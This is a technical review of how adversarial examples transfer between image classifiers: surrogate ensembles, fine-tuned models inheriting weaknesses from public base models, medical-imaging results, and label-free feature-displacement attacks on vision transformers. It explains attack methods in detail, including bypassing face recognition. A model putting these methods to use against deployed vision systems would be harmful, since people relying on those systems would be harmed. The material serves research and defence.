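Because some attackers need a particular wrong answer, Waseda and colleagues separated cases where the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate from cases where it gives a different wrong one. For each architecture they trained three models. Two started from the same initial weights and differed only in dropout and the order of the training data, while the third started from different weights. They scored only adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate and were made from images the models had classified correctly.

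When the target was fooled, it usually gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. But even the most similar models, which had started from identical weights, sometimes gave different wrong labels. This happened for about 20% of the examples in a single-step attack towards a chosen label on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Increasing the budget produced more matching mistakes but did not reduce the different ones.

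Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that attacks transfer because separately trained models learn similar non-robust features. Waseda and colleagues add that two models can give those features different weight. For example, an altered photograph of a cat might contain faint patterns typical of both dogs and frogs, and one model might respond more to the dog patterns while the other responds more to the frog patterns.

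To test this, Waseda and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images so that one ResNet-18 would give each image a random wrong label and a second, trained from the same initial weights, would give it a different wrong label. They then trained new ResNet-18 networks on the altered images, labelled with either the first model's wrong labels or the second's. On ordinary test images the new networks were 50.1% and 59.2% accurate, where guessing would give 10%. The altered images therefore contained useful features of both wrong classes. This shows that the explanation is possible, though they don't claim it covers every case.

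### Why several surrogates work better than one

An attacker who can train one surrogate can train more, and average their gradients. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is

gᵢ = c + uᵢ

where c is the part that the training recipe produces whatever the seed, and uᵢ is the part that depends on the seed. The average over N surrogates is c + (u₁ + … + u_N)/N. If the seed-dependent parts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the squared length of what remains is about 1/N of its value for a single surrogate. The target's gradient is c plus a seed-dependent part of its own. If r is the squared length of a typical u divided by that of c, the cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's is roughly

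1 / √((1 + r/N)(1 + r))

If r were 3, for example, the cosine would be 0.25 with one surrogate, 0.40 with five and 0.46 with fifteen. Adding more surrogates could never raise it above 0.5, because averaging doesn't recover the part that depends on the target's seed. The attack can still succeed nearly every time, since it only has to push the input across a decision boundary.

*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) measured the gain from extra surrogates that shared the target's architecture. In one test, attacks succeeded 65.0% of the time when computed on a single network, 94.5% with five separately trained networks and 98.5% with fifteen. Most of the gain came from the first few extra surrogates, as the formula predicts. The gain was mostly smaller for a fully connected network on MNIST. In one test, the success rate rose from 17.2% with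 one surrogate to 26.2% with five and 26.5% with fifteen.

A drawback of averaging is that the attack can no longer use weaknesses that only one surrogate has. When Waseda and colleagues added a DenseNet-121 to a ResNet-18 surrogate, the number of examples that made a VGG-16 target give the chosen wrong label rose from 426 to 842 out of 5,000. But the number that failed to fool the ResNet-18 rose from 414 to 1,988. Because the added surrogate had a different architecture, this result doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives a theoretical account of the same trade-off, in which an example transfers less well the more information it carries about its particular surrogates.

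### Average rates and single attempts

Katzir and Elovici argue that average transfer rates exaggerate the threat, because many attackers can't risk failing. In their example, someone with an 80% chance of getting past an airport's face recognition system would still have a one-in-five chance of being caught. They conclude that without the target model's weights, it is "practically impossible" to predict whether a given example will fool the model.

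They trained two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their initial weights and attacked both with identical settings. Matching examples from the two had the same outcome against the targets 80% of the time when any wrong label counted as a success, and 82% when the label had to match the surrogate's. Many of these agreements came from examples that fooled none of the targets. With those removed, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

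The lower figures understate how predictable transfer is, because the calculation leaves out the examples that fail, and an attacker benefits from knowing which those are. An attacker who knows the full training recipe can also repeat Katzir and Elovici's experiment by training many copies and measuring the share that each example fools. Because the target was trained by the same process, that share estimates the example's chance of success. On MNIST, though, very few images had an average transfer rate of 80% or more, so this attacker would usually learn the odds without getting close to certainty.

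Using several surrogates makes an attack more likely to transfer. If an attack succeeds 98.5% of the time, someone who always predicts success will rarely be wrong. That rate comes from different networks and a different attack than Katzir and Elovici used, so it doesn't overturn their measurements, but it does count against their general claim that transfer can't be predicted without the target's weights.

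An average can also hide differences between images. A rate of 65% could mean that every image has a 65% chance of working, or that 65% of images always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who can choose the image may be able to find one that is almost certain to work, but the person at the airport doesn't have that choice because they have to use their own face.

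## Why does a fine-tuned model keep the weak points of its base?

An attacker who downloads a base model has the weights the developer started from. How much those weights help depends on how much fine-tuning changes the backbone and how the new head uses the backbone's features.

### When the backbone stays frozen

In linear probing, the private model computes f(x) = Wφ(x). Here φ is the public backbone and W is the private head, which has one row of weights for each class. A perturbation δ shifts the features by

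Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x)

The private model uses the same φ, so an attacker who has only the base model can compute Δ exactly.

The model's margin for the correct class y over a wrong class j is the difference between their scores, (W_y − W_j) · φ(x). The attack changes this margin by (W_y − W_j) · Δ, and the predicted label changes if the margin over any wrong class falls below zero.

In an invented case with three features, an image has a margin of 1.5 over the nearest wrong class, and an attack shifts its features by (−2, 0, 0). If the private head's margin vector, W_y − W_j, is (1, 1, 0), the margin changes by −2 and falls to −0.5, so the label flips. If the margin vector is (0, 1, 1), the margin stays at 1.5, because that vector gives no weight to the feature that moved. So an attack can move the features without changing the label. The attack is more likely to succeed on a task with many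 classes, because each wrong class has its own margin vector and only one margin has to fall below zero.

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for this setting. An attack cannot change the answer if, for every wrong class, the length of Δ is at most the margin divided by the length of the margin vector. In the example, both margin vectors have length √2, so the guarantee covers shifts of up to 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The attack's shift of 2 exceeds the limit for both heads but fools only one, so exceeding the limit doesn't mean that an attack will succeed.

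The guarantee can fall far below the model's measured robustness. Nern and colleagues trained a linear probe for CIFAR-10 on a backbone adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. The guarantee held for only 13.4% of the test images, but the model classified 42.2% correctly under attack.

They also measured how far an attacker can shift a backbone's features on average, which requires neither labels nor the private head. For a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, this sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet photographs and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. A linear probe on Fashion-MNIST was 87% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. A backbone that resists attacks on its own training data can therefore be very vulnerable to attacks on a private task's data. These attackers could see the head, so the figures are a worst case for attacks by someone who has only the base.

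An attacker who doesn't know the private head can compute the attack through a different one, such as the base model's original classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient of the usual classification loss is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ (p − y)

where J(x) lists how strongly each feature responds to each pixel, p is the model's predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Two models with the same frozen backbone share J but differ in W and p. If a few directions in the image move the features much more than the rest do, the gradients for most heads will lean towards those directions, which helps the attack transfer.

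The difference in p between the surrogate and the target can grow during an attack with many steps. Because the attacker optimises the example on the surrogate, the target's prediction is probably less wrong than the surrogate's from the first step onwards. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) suggests that this makes the two models' gradients diverge, so the next step is less effective on the target and the difference in p may grow further.

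### When the whole model is fine-tuned

Full fine-tuning replaces the backbone φ with a new one, φ′. If r(x) = φ′(x) − φ(x) is the drift in an input's features, the attack now shifts the private features by

φ′(x + δ) − φ′(x) = Δ + r(x + δ) − r(x)

An attack can still work after large drift. If the clean and altered images drift by the same amount, the two drift terms cancel and the attack shifts the private features by exactly Δ. If they drift differently, the shift changes and the attack can fail. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the margin in the earlier example at 1.5 and the margin vector at (1, 1, 0), but changes the attack's feature shift from (−2, 0, 0) to (−1.2, 0.3, 0). The margin then falls by 0.9, to 0.6, and the label stays the same.

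In the first-order account, transfer depends on how closely the fine-tuned model's gradients still align with the base model's. A very small linear model gives one reason to expect some alignment to remain.

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two inputs are equal in every training example. On those examples, the weights affect the output only through their sum. The base model has weights (3, −2), which sum to 1, and the private task requires a sum of 2. Because the inputs are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and ends at (3.5, −1.5).

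An attacker who wants to raise the output uses the base model's weights to choose a step of +ε on the first input and −ε on the second. This raises the fine-tuned model's output by 5ε, the most any step of that size could. A model trained from scratch on the private task, starting from (−1, 0), would end at (0.5, 1.5) and be just as accurate, but the same step would lower its output by ε.

The attack works on the fine-tuned model because it makes the two inputs unequal, which never happens in training. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't correct the model's response to unequal inputs, and the base model's response remains. Katzir and Elovici's point about random initial weights and sparse examples also applies here, with the base model's weights in place of the random ones.

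Real networks aren't linear, and long training on varied data can change much more of what they inherited. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training, would also gradually reduce the inherited difference between the two weights in the example. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) found that fine-tuned weights stay near the pretrained ones, and that they move less when the new dataset resembles the pretraining data. An attack developed on the base model should therefore be more likely to work when the private task is close to the original one.

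Nern and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can greatly raise or lower a backbone's sensitivity. With the robust CIFAR-100 backbone, full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised sensitivity from 0.98 to 8.93, and accuracy under attack was 3.9%, compared with 42.2% for the linear probe. A penalty on feature drift can therefore serve as a defence when the base is robust. With the ImageNet backbone, full fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST lowered sensitivity from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.5%. In these experiments, sensitivity before fine-tuning did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning. The attacks were white-box attacks on each finished model, so the results don't measure how well an attack on the base would have transferred.

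### One region of low loss

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) studied how far fine-tuned models move from their base and from one another. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained the same architecture from random weights for comparison. The new tasks were diagnosing chest X-rays and recognising objects in photographs, clip art and quick drawings, each with 50,000 training images.

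For each pair of trained models, they tested a series of networks whose weights were mixtures of the two:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, for λ between 0 and 1

If performance drops sharply as the weights of two models are gradually mixed, there is a barrier between the models. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some mixtures did slightly better than either model. Models trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them, which was only slightly smaller when they started from the same random weights. Mixing models fine-tuned on different kinds of image, such as photographs and clip art, also improved performance. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models all lie in one region of low loss.

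They also compared the models' features using centred kernel alignment, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely two networks agree on which images are alike.

| Models compared | X-rays, first layer | X-rays, last block | Clip art, first layer | Clip art, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two fine-tuned models | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
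| Fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Two models trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Fine-tuning mostly preserved the early features but could change the late ones a great deal. On X-rays, the fine-tuned model's last block was no more similar to the base's last block than to that of a model trained from scratch. An attack that changes the base's final features could have little effect on such a fine-tuned model, even though the two models lie in the same low-loss region.

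Neyshabur and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models make similar mistakes, but their clip-art results only weakly support this. Of the images that at least one of two fine-tuned models misclassified, 72% were misclassified by both, compared with 77% for two models trained from scratch. The fine-tuned pair disagreed on fewer images mainly because they made fewer mistakes.

A low-loss path between two models is also weak evidence that their input gradients are similar. Average loss on ordinary images stays low as the weights change along the path, but an attacker needs to know how the loss on one image changes with its pixels. In the two-input example, the fine-tuned weights (3.5, −1.5) and the from-scratch weights (0.5, 1.5) both sum to 2, as does every mixture of them, so there is no loss barrier between the models. Yet the cosine between their input gradients is about −0.08.

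Two networks can have the same input gradients even when a loss barrier separates them. For example, reordering a network's hidden units can put a barrier between it and the original, but leaves its input gradients unchanged. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths typically appear when models share the early part of training, or when researchers reorder one model's hidden units to match the other's.

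Closeness in weights is better evidence. If a model's gradients vary smoothly with its weights, a small enough change in the weights can't alter the gradients much. On clip art, two fine-tuned models were 178 units apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch. On X-rays the difference was much smaller, with distances of 200 and 255. These distances alone don't determine how well the gradients align, but Demontis and colleagues point out that the alignment is very fast to compute and doesn't require simulating an attack.

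Fine-tuned models don't always stay in one region, either. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied text classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT language model with only the seed changed. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the models formed two clusters separated by barriers. Models in one cluster relied on word overlap between the sentences, while those in the other used shortcuts based on sentence structure. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued. Two private models with the same base therefore won't necessarily rely on the same features.

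### Attacking a fine-tuned model through its source

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, measured transfer directly, under three ways of training the surrogate (model A) and the target (model B):

- **Scratch:** each model starts from random weights and learns only its own dataset.
- **Fine-tune:** model B starts from the trained weights of model A and is then fine-tuned on its own data.
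- **CommonInit:** both models start from a third model, C, and each is fine-tuned on its own dataset.

The attacker computed FGSM perturbations on model A for test images from model B's task, without querying model B. The two tasks had the same labels, so the attacker could use model A's loss.

In one experiment, model A learned from 60,000 MNIST digits and model B from only 74 digits in USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Attacks crafted on model A could change each pixel by up to about 16 levels out of 255. Model B's accuracy under attack stayed above 80% when it was trained from scratch. It was 70.59% in the CommonInit version, where both models started from a model C trained on photographs of house numbers, and only 17.53% when model B was fine-tuned from model A. Model B was thus far more vulnerable when it started from model A's weights than when the two models shared an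 ancestor.

Zhang, Song and colleagues also compared the transferred attack with a white-box one, using

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

where a_b is accuracy under the transferred attack and a_w is accuracy under white-box FGSM. A lower γ means that the transferred attack comes closer to the white-box one. Fine-tuning usually lowered γ, but it also made models more resistant to white-box FGSM, which lowers γ even if transfer doesn't improve. For example, fine-tuning a house-number model on MNIST raised accuracy under white-box attack from 50.86% to 84.96%. If a transferred attack had left both models at 85%, γ would have been 0.67 for the model trained from scratch and about 0 for the fine-tuned one. The fall in accuracy on USPS is therefore more convincing evidence than γ.

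On USPS, γ fell below zero for the fine-tuned model, so adversarial examples made on the source model did more damage than those made on the fine-tuned model itself. This can happen because FGSM takes a single step and can miss the best perturbation. A stronger white-box attack might have reversed the result.

Task similarity also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned models for MNIST, attacks transferred better from a source trained on USPS than from one trained on house numbers. The main exception was in CommonInit, where γ was higher than for models trained from scratch when both models started from an MNIST model and then learned from digits on coloured backgrounds. The researchers suspect that handwritten digits were too unlike the new data.

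### Pretraining in medical imaging

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested how pretraining affects vulnerability to attack in three tasks. The tasks were detecting diabetic eye disease, classifying chest X-rays and finding cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights. In the main experiment, they trained the surrogate and target models on the same medical images. The attacks could change each pixel by up to about 2.6 levels out of 255.

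The table gives the target's AUC under attack, averaged over FGSM and PGD. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means every pair is ranked in the wrong order. Without an attack, the pretrained models scored 0.94 on eyes, 0.78 on X-rays and 0.87 on lymph nodes, and the randomly initialized ones scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.87.

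| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Architecture | Eyes | X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | Same | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | Random | Same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | Random | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
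| Random | ImageNet | Different | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Random | Different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Attacks on the eye and X-ray classifiers were much more effective when both the classifier and the model used to craft the attack were pretrained, even when their architectures differed. The damage depended on the pattern of each perturbation, not just its size. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels keeps its size but destroys its pattern, and the shuffled perturbations barely changed the classifiers' AUC.

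The attacks were strongest when both models were pretrained, and the mixed pairs help to explain this increase. On eyes and X-rays, pretrained surrogates did not produce stronger attacks on randomly initialized targets, as they should have if they were simply better surrogates. On eyes, pretrained targets resisted attacks from randomly initialized surrogates well, so they were not simply easier to fool.

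Pretraining reduced transfer on the lymph node task. It had improved ordinary accuracy most on eye images, less on X-rays, and not at all on lymph nodes. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the more a model benefits from pretraining, the more of its ImageNet features it keeps, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

Another test came closer to the position of an attacker without the private data. The targets were trained on a small dataset, and the surrogates on a larger one that shared no images with it. For the eye classifier, with about 3,900 images, the attack cut the pretrained target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it didn't. The randomly initialized target's AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but that target was barely better than guessing before the attack. On lymph nodes, pretraining now increased transfer slightly. This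 would make sense if training on the full dataset had erased more of what the models inherited.

### Shared weights or shared pretraining data?

Two models built from the same pretrained weights also share the pretraining data. Either the shared weights or the shared data could give them similar weak points. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks that share training data but no weights.

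Inception-v3 and Densenet-121 can't start from the same weights, so the increase in transfer between them must have another cause. Shared ImageNet data is the obvious candidate, though training on any large set of photographs might have the same effect. Pretraining both models lowered the eye classifier's AUC under attack by 0.31 when the architectures differed, and by 0.44 when they matched and shared weights could also contribute. On X-rays the reductions were 0.14 and 0.17. Most of the increase therefore seems not to have needed shared weights. The eye figures may understate the effect of shared weights, because the AUC had already reached zero and couldn't fall further.

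The lymph-node results are also evidence against a simple explanation based on shared weights. Attacks transferred less well between two models of the same architecture that started from identical pretrained weights than between models that started from different random weights.

The experiments on digits can't separate the effect of shared training data from that of shared weights. Under Fine-tune, model B inherited both model A's weights and whatever model A had learned from its data, while under Scratch it inherited neither. To tell the two apart, the researchers could train a second copy of model A on the same data with a new seed, fine-tune model B from that copy, and attack model B with adversarial examples made on the original model A. If accuracy under attack stayed near 17.53%, shared data would be enough to explain the result, but if it rose towards 80%, the shared weights would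 be responsible.

For base models in general, the equivalent test compares attacks made with four surrogates against the same private model. The surrogates should match in architecture, accuracy and any fine-tuning.

| Surrogate's starting point | Same weights as the target's base | Same pretraining images |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own base | Yes | Yes |
| A base retrained on the same images with a new seed | No | Yes |
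| A base trained on different images from the same source | No | No |
| Random weights | No | No |

The gap in transfer between the target's own base and the retrained base measures the effect of sharing weights. The gap between the retrained base and the one trained on different images measures the effect of sharing examples. Any advantage that the base trained on different images still has over random weights comes from pretraining on that kind of image in general. The effect of shared weights cannot be tested without shared data, because the weights are learned from that data.

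Research on detecting stolen models comes close to this control. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) built adversarial examples that fool a source model and models derived from it, but not models trained independently for the same task. To find these examples, they trained 18 derived models on labels produced by the source and 18 independent models on the true labels, using the same training data for both. On CIFAR-10, they could use the examples to distinguish new derived models from independent ones perfectly.

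Some weak points can therefore pass from one model to another without appearing in every model trained on the same data. But Lukas and colleagues selected the examples for this property, so the result doesn't show how common such weak points are. Many of the derived models also started from new weights and copied only the source model's labels, so shared weights can't explain all of the transfer.

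*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar separation using perturbations designed to work on many inputs. The fingerprints of pirated models were mixed in with the original's, and those of similar models that weren't copies lay further away. There too, the researchers had trained the detector to find this difference, so the experiment can't measure how much an ordinary attack gains from shared weights.

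## How can the base model be used to attack one input when the private task is unknown?

FGSM and PGD raise the loss for the correct label. An attacker with only the base model often can't compute that loss, because the base has no output for the private labels. A base trained on ImageNet scores 1,000 categories of objects and animals, while the private model built on it might match photographs of irises to their owners. Some base models have no classifier at all. In the digit experiments by Zhang, Song and colleagues, both tasks had the same ten labels, so the problem didn't arise.

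The attacker can still use the backbone to compute the features of any image, so most attacks on fine-tuned models replace the usual loss with an objective defined on those features.

### Copying the features of another image

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, made the base "see" one image as another. To alter an image x so that the private model labels it like a second image t, their attack solves

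minimise ‖T(x′) − T(t)‖ subject to d(x′, x) < P

Here T(x) is the output of the base's first K layers, d measures how different two images look to a person, and P is the perturbation budget. If the developer froze those K layers, and x′ and t produce the same output at layer K, every later layer receives the same input for both. The private model must then give them the same label, whatever its later weights are. A small budget rarely allows an exact match, so the attack looks for the closest match within the budget.

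The attacker must know which layers the developer froze and have one image of the class they want the model to predict. To cause any mistake, rather than a specific one, the attacker tries five images from different classes and keeps the closest match. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested four private models, each adapted in the way that gave it the highest accuracy.

| Private task | Layers frozen | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
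|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

Success fell as the developer retrained more layers, but the tasks, base models and budgets also varied, so freezing layers may not explain the whole difference. The success rates for a chosen label are the better guide because the iris model was so sensitive to noise that almost any perturbation made it give some wrong answer.

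Success also depended on which layer the attack matched. Against the face model, the attack worked more than 88% of the time at layer 13 or deeper, but only 1.2% of the time at layer 10. Early layers respond to lines and edges, which a small perturbation can't easily rearrange. Against the traffic-sign model, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one, because the developer's training had changed every later layer.

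Full fine-tuning doesn't always protect a model. Wang, Yao and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial to build a classifier that tells ants from bees. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they trained only the last layer and 87.4% when they fine-tuned every layer. They fine-tuned for only 25 epochs at a low learning rate, which probably changed the weights very little. With two classes, any mistake produces the attacker's chosen label, so the attack was easier here than on the flower task, which has 102 classes.

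An attacker who doesn't know which base the developer used can sometimes find out with a few queries. If only the last layer is new, the private model's scores are Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the base's features for image x and b is the layer's constant terms. An image whose features are all zero therefore has scores equal to b. These terms were nearly equal in all seven models tested. The researchers made zero-feature images for each candidate base, and the right candidate's images produced unusually even scores. The method failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose developers had retrained more than the last layer.

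These results are dated. They come from convolutional networks and 2018 tutorials, and many developers now use vision transformers as their base models. Newer attacks also don't need the second image.

### Switching on a single feature

Someone trying to get past a face or voice check may have no sample from any enrolled person. For this case, Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, designed an attack that uses only the base. It picks one of the 4,096 features in the last layer of VGG-Face, a published face-recognition model, and searches for an image that drives this feature to about 1,000 while keeping the others at or below zero. Its loss is

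γ(φᵢ(x) − 1000)² + β Σ max(0, φₗ(x))²

where i is the chosen feature, the sum runs over all the others, and γ and β weight the two parts. A later step in the network turns negative values into zero, so the attack has no need to correct them.

When only one feature is active, each class's score is that feature's value times the class's weight on it, ignoring constant terms. In an invented example, two classes have weights of 0.02 and 0.01 on the feature. At an ordinary value of 20, their scores are 0.4 and 0.2, and the model is 55% confident in the first class. At 1,000, the scores are 20 and 10, and its confidence exceeds 99.99%. The attacker doesn't know which class the model will choose but can be fairly sure that it will choose one with high confidence.

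When the private model recognised five people, 87.8% of the images made it name one of them with at least 99% confidence. With 20 people, the rate was 79.2%. Photographs of strangers had the same effect 12.6% of the time. It took an average of 48 images to trigger all five identities at least once, and 413 to trigger all 20.

The attack has no perturbation budget and can start from a blank image, so its images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. It also depends on extreme feature values. The largest feature averaged about 24 for ordinary faces and never exceeded 47.2. When Rezaei and Liu capped the largest feature of their attack images at 50, 100 or 200, the success rate fell below 1%, so a developer who checks for abnormal features could block most of these images. Later attacks keep to a small perturbation budget and start from a real input.

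### Borrowing the base model's own labels

Wang, Yao and colleagues also attacked the base model's original classifier with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a model. Fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled any of their four private models.

*Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry et al., 2020) reports more success with PGD. The attack pushes the image towards a class to which the base model assigns a high probability for the clean image. The image need not belong to any of the base model's classes. For instance, an upsampled CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse still activates some ImageNet classes more than others, and moving the image between those classes changes features that the private head may also use. The attack worked better when the base model ranked the target class as likely than when it ranked it as unlikely.

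With 80 steps and a budget of 8 levels, the attack raised a CIFAR-10 linear probe's error from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the base model. The paper describes the private model as a ResNet-50 but the attacked backbone as "the same" ResNet-18, so it is unclear whether the two shared weights.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Attacks that minimize the change to the input, such as Carlini–Wagner, tend to transfer poorly, whereas PGD keeps changing the input until its steps run out and can move the features much further.

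An attacker who has labelled images of the private classes can use each class's average features in place of the head. Abdelkader and colleagues found that this worked about as well as ordinary PGD in a test between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. At a budget of 8 levels, it reduced the target's accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for PGD.

### Pushing the features away from their clean value

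Feature displacement needs no labels, no second image and no knowledge of the task. The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises

1 − cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x))

with no entry of δ larger than ε. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is at its maximum on the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so an attack has to begin from a slightly noisy copy to have a direction to follow.

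In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) subtract the average feature vector, μ, before computing the cosine between an image's original and attacked features. Some backbones give every image a large component in common, which can hide a big change in the rest of the features. For example, if μ is (10, 0) and an attack moves an image's features from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the ordinary cosine is 0.98, but the cosine after subtracting μ is −1.

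The centred version also suggests why displacement can work against a head the attacker has never seen. If z = φ(x) − μ, a linear head's score for class j is

Wⱼ · μ + Wⱼ · z

plus a constant. The first term is the same for every image. If the attack reverses z, the second term changes sign for every class, so the class that this image favoured most becomes the one it favours least. That holds for any W. The label survives only if the first term and the constant favour it strongly enough. Few attacks will reverse z exactly, though, so success isn't guaranteed.

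Pulfer and colleagues attacked 18 pretrained vision transformers, including several versions of DINOv2, using 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 levels. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each one. They tested classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel), image retrieval, captioning and answering questions about images. For each task, they compared displacement with attacks designed for that task, keeping the root-mean-square change equal at about 2.6 levels per pixel.

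They found that a task-specific attack did the most damage on its own task but transferred poorly to others, while displacement damaged a range of tasks with the same altered image. The private models for classification and segmentation kept the backbone frozen, so these results cover the case where the attacker doesn't know the task but the backbone is unchanged.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the task. Their attack displaces the features and disrupts the transformer's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. With a budget of only 2 levels, they attacked three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes.

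| Attack | Uses labels | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Features and attention | No | 98.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Features only | No | 97.9% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Attention only | No | 86.4% | 85.5% | 83.5% |

Going without labels lowered the attack's success rate by less than three percentage points. But even single-step FGSM fooled these models at least 99.7% of the time, so the test was too easy to separate strong attacks. Attacking attention as well as displacing features raised the success rate by less than one point here. Silva and colleagues report that attacks on attention are more useful against captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on detail in particular parts of the image.

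### Choosing a layer when the weights have changed

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies displacement to private models whose weights or features changed during fine-tuning. For each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between each clean token and its perturbed version, then averages over the tokens. Whichever layer an attack uses, it tends to fool the fine-tuned model more often when it pushes this average lower on the base model.

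The best layer depended on how the base had learned. It was one of the first three of 12 layers for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches, and around the eighth for DINO, which learns to give different views of an image similar features. For AugReg, trained on labelled images, it was one of the last two. The attack therefore chooses layers separately for each image:

1. It attacks the first layer with three large steps and stops if the average cosine falls below 0.25.
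2. Otherwise, it attacks all the layers from a third of the way up to the last, all at once.
3. It picks the four layers with the lowest cosine, starts again from a noisy copy of the image, and attacks only those four.

All of this uses only the base model. But the researchers tuned the attack's settings and reported the best results, and an attacker who couldn't test against the target couldn't choose settings this way.

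They fine-tuned each base model on ten image datasets in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules beside the frozen layers. The perturbation budget was 10 levels. The success rate is the share of all test images that the model misclassified under attack, including those it misclassified without the attack. The table gives the average success rate, with the average error on clean images in brackets, calculated from the accuracies they report.

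| Base | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.4% (13.4%) | 95.8% (15.8%) | 95.2% (18.1%) |
| MAE | 94.8% (17.6%) | 95.6% (13.7%) | 94.9% (14.9%) |
| DINO | 88.1% (11.7%) | 94.3% (13.1%) | 95.9% (15.3%) |
| Average | 93.1% (14.2%) | 95.2% (14.2%) | 95.3% (16.1%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient tuning leaves models more vulnerable than full fine-tuning, because it changes the base model's features less. The averages are only weak evidence for this, because about nine tenths of the average gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from two of the 30 comparisons, both with DINO. In those two, the attack's success rate was 74.8% with full fine-tuning and 90.3% with LoRA on CIFAR-10, and 37.1% and 78.0% on photographs of house numbers. With AugReg, full fine-tuning left models slightly more vulnerable.

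Most of the rates are too high to show much difference, so weaker attacks are more informative. NRDM, an older feature attack that always uses the same layer, succeeded 82.5% of the time against full fine-tuning, 85.8% against LoRA and 92.5% against AdaptFormer. AugReg again showed no such gap. In a separate test with an adversarially pretrained base, attacks succeeded nearly 10 percentage points more often against LoRA than against full fine-tuning, though clean accuracy was similar. The finding therefore seems to hold for some bases, but it isn't a general rule.

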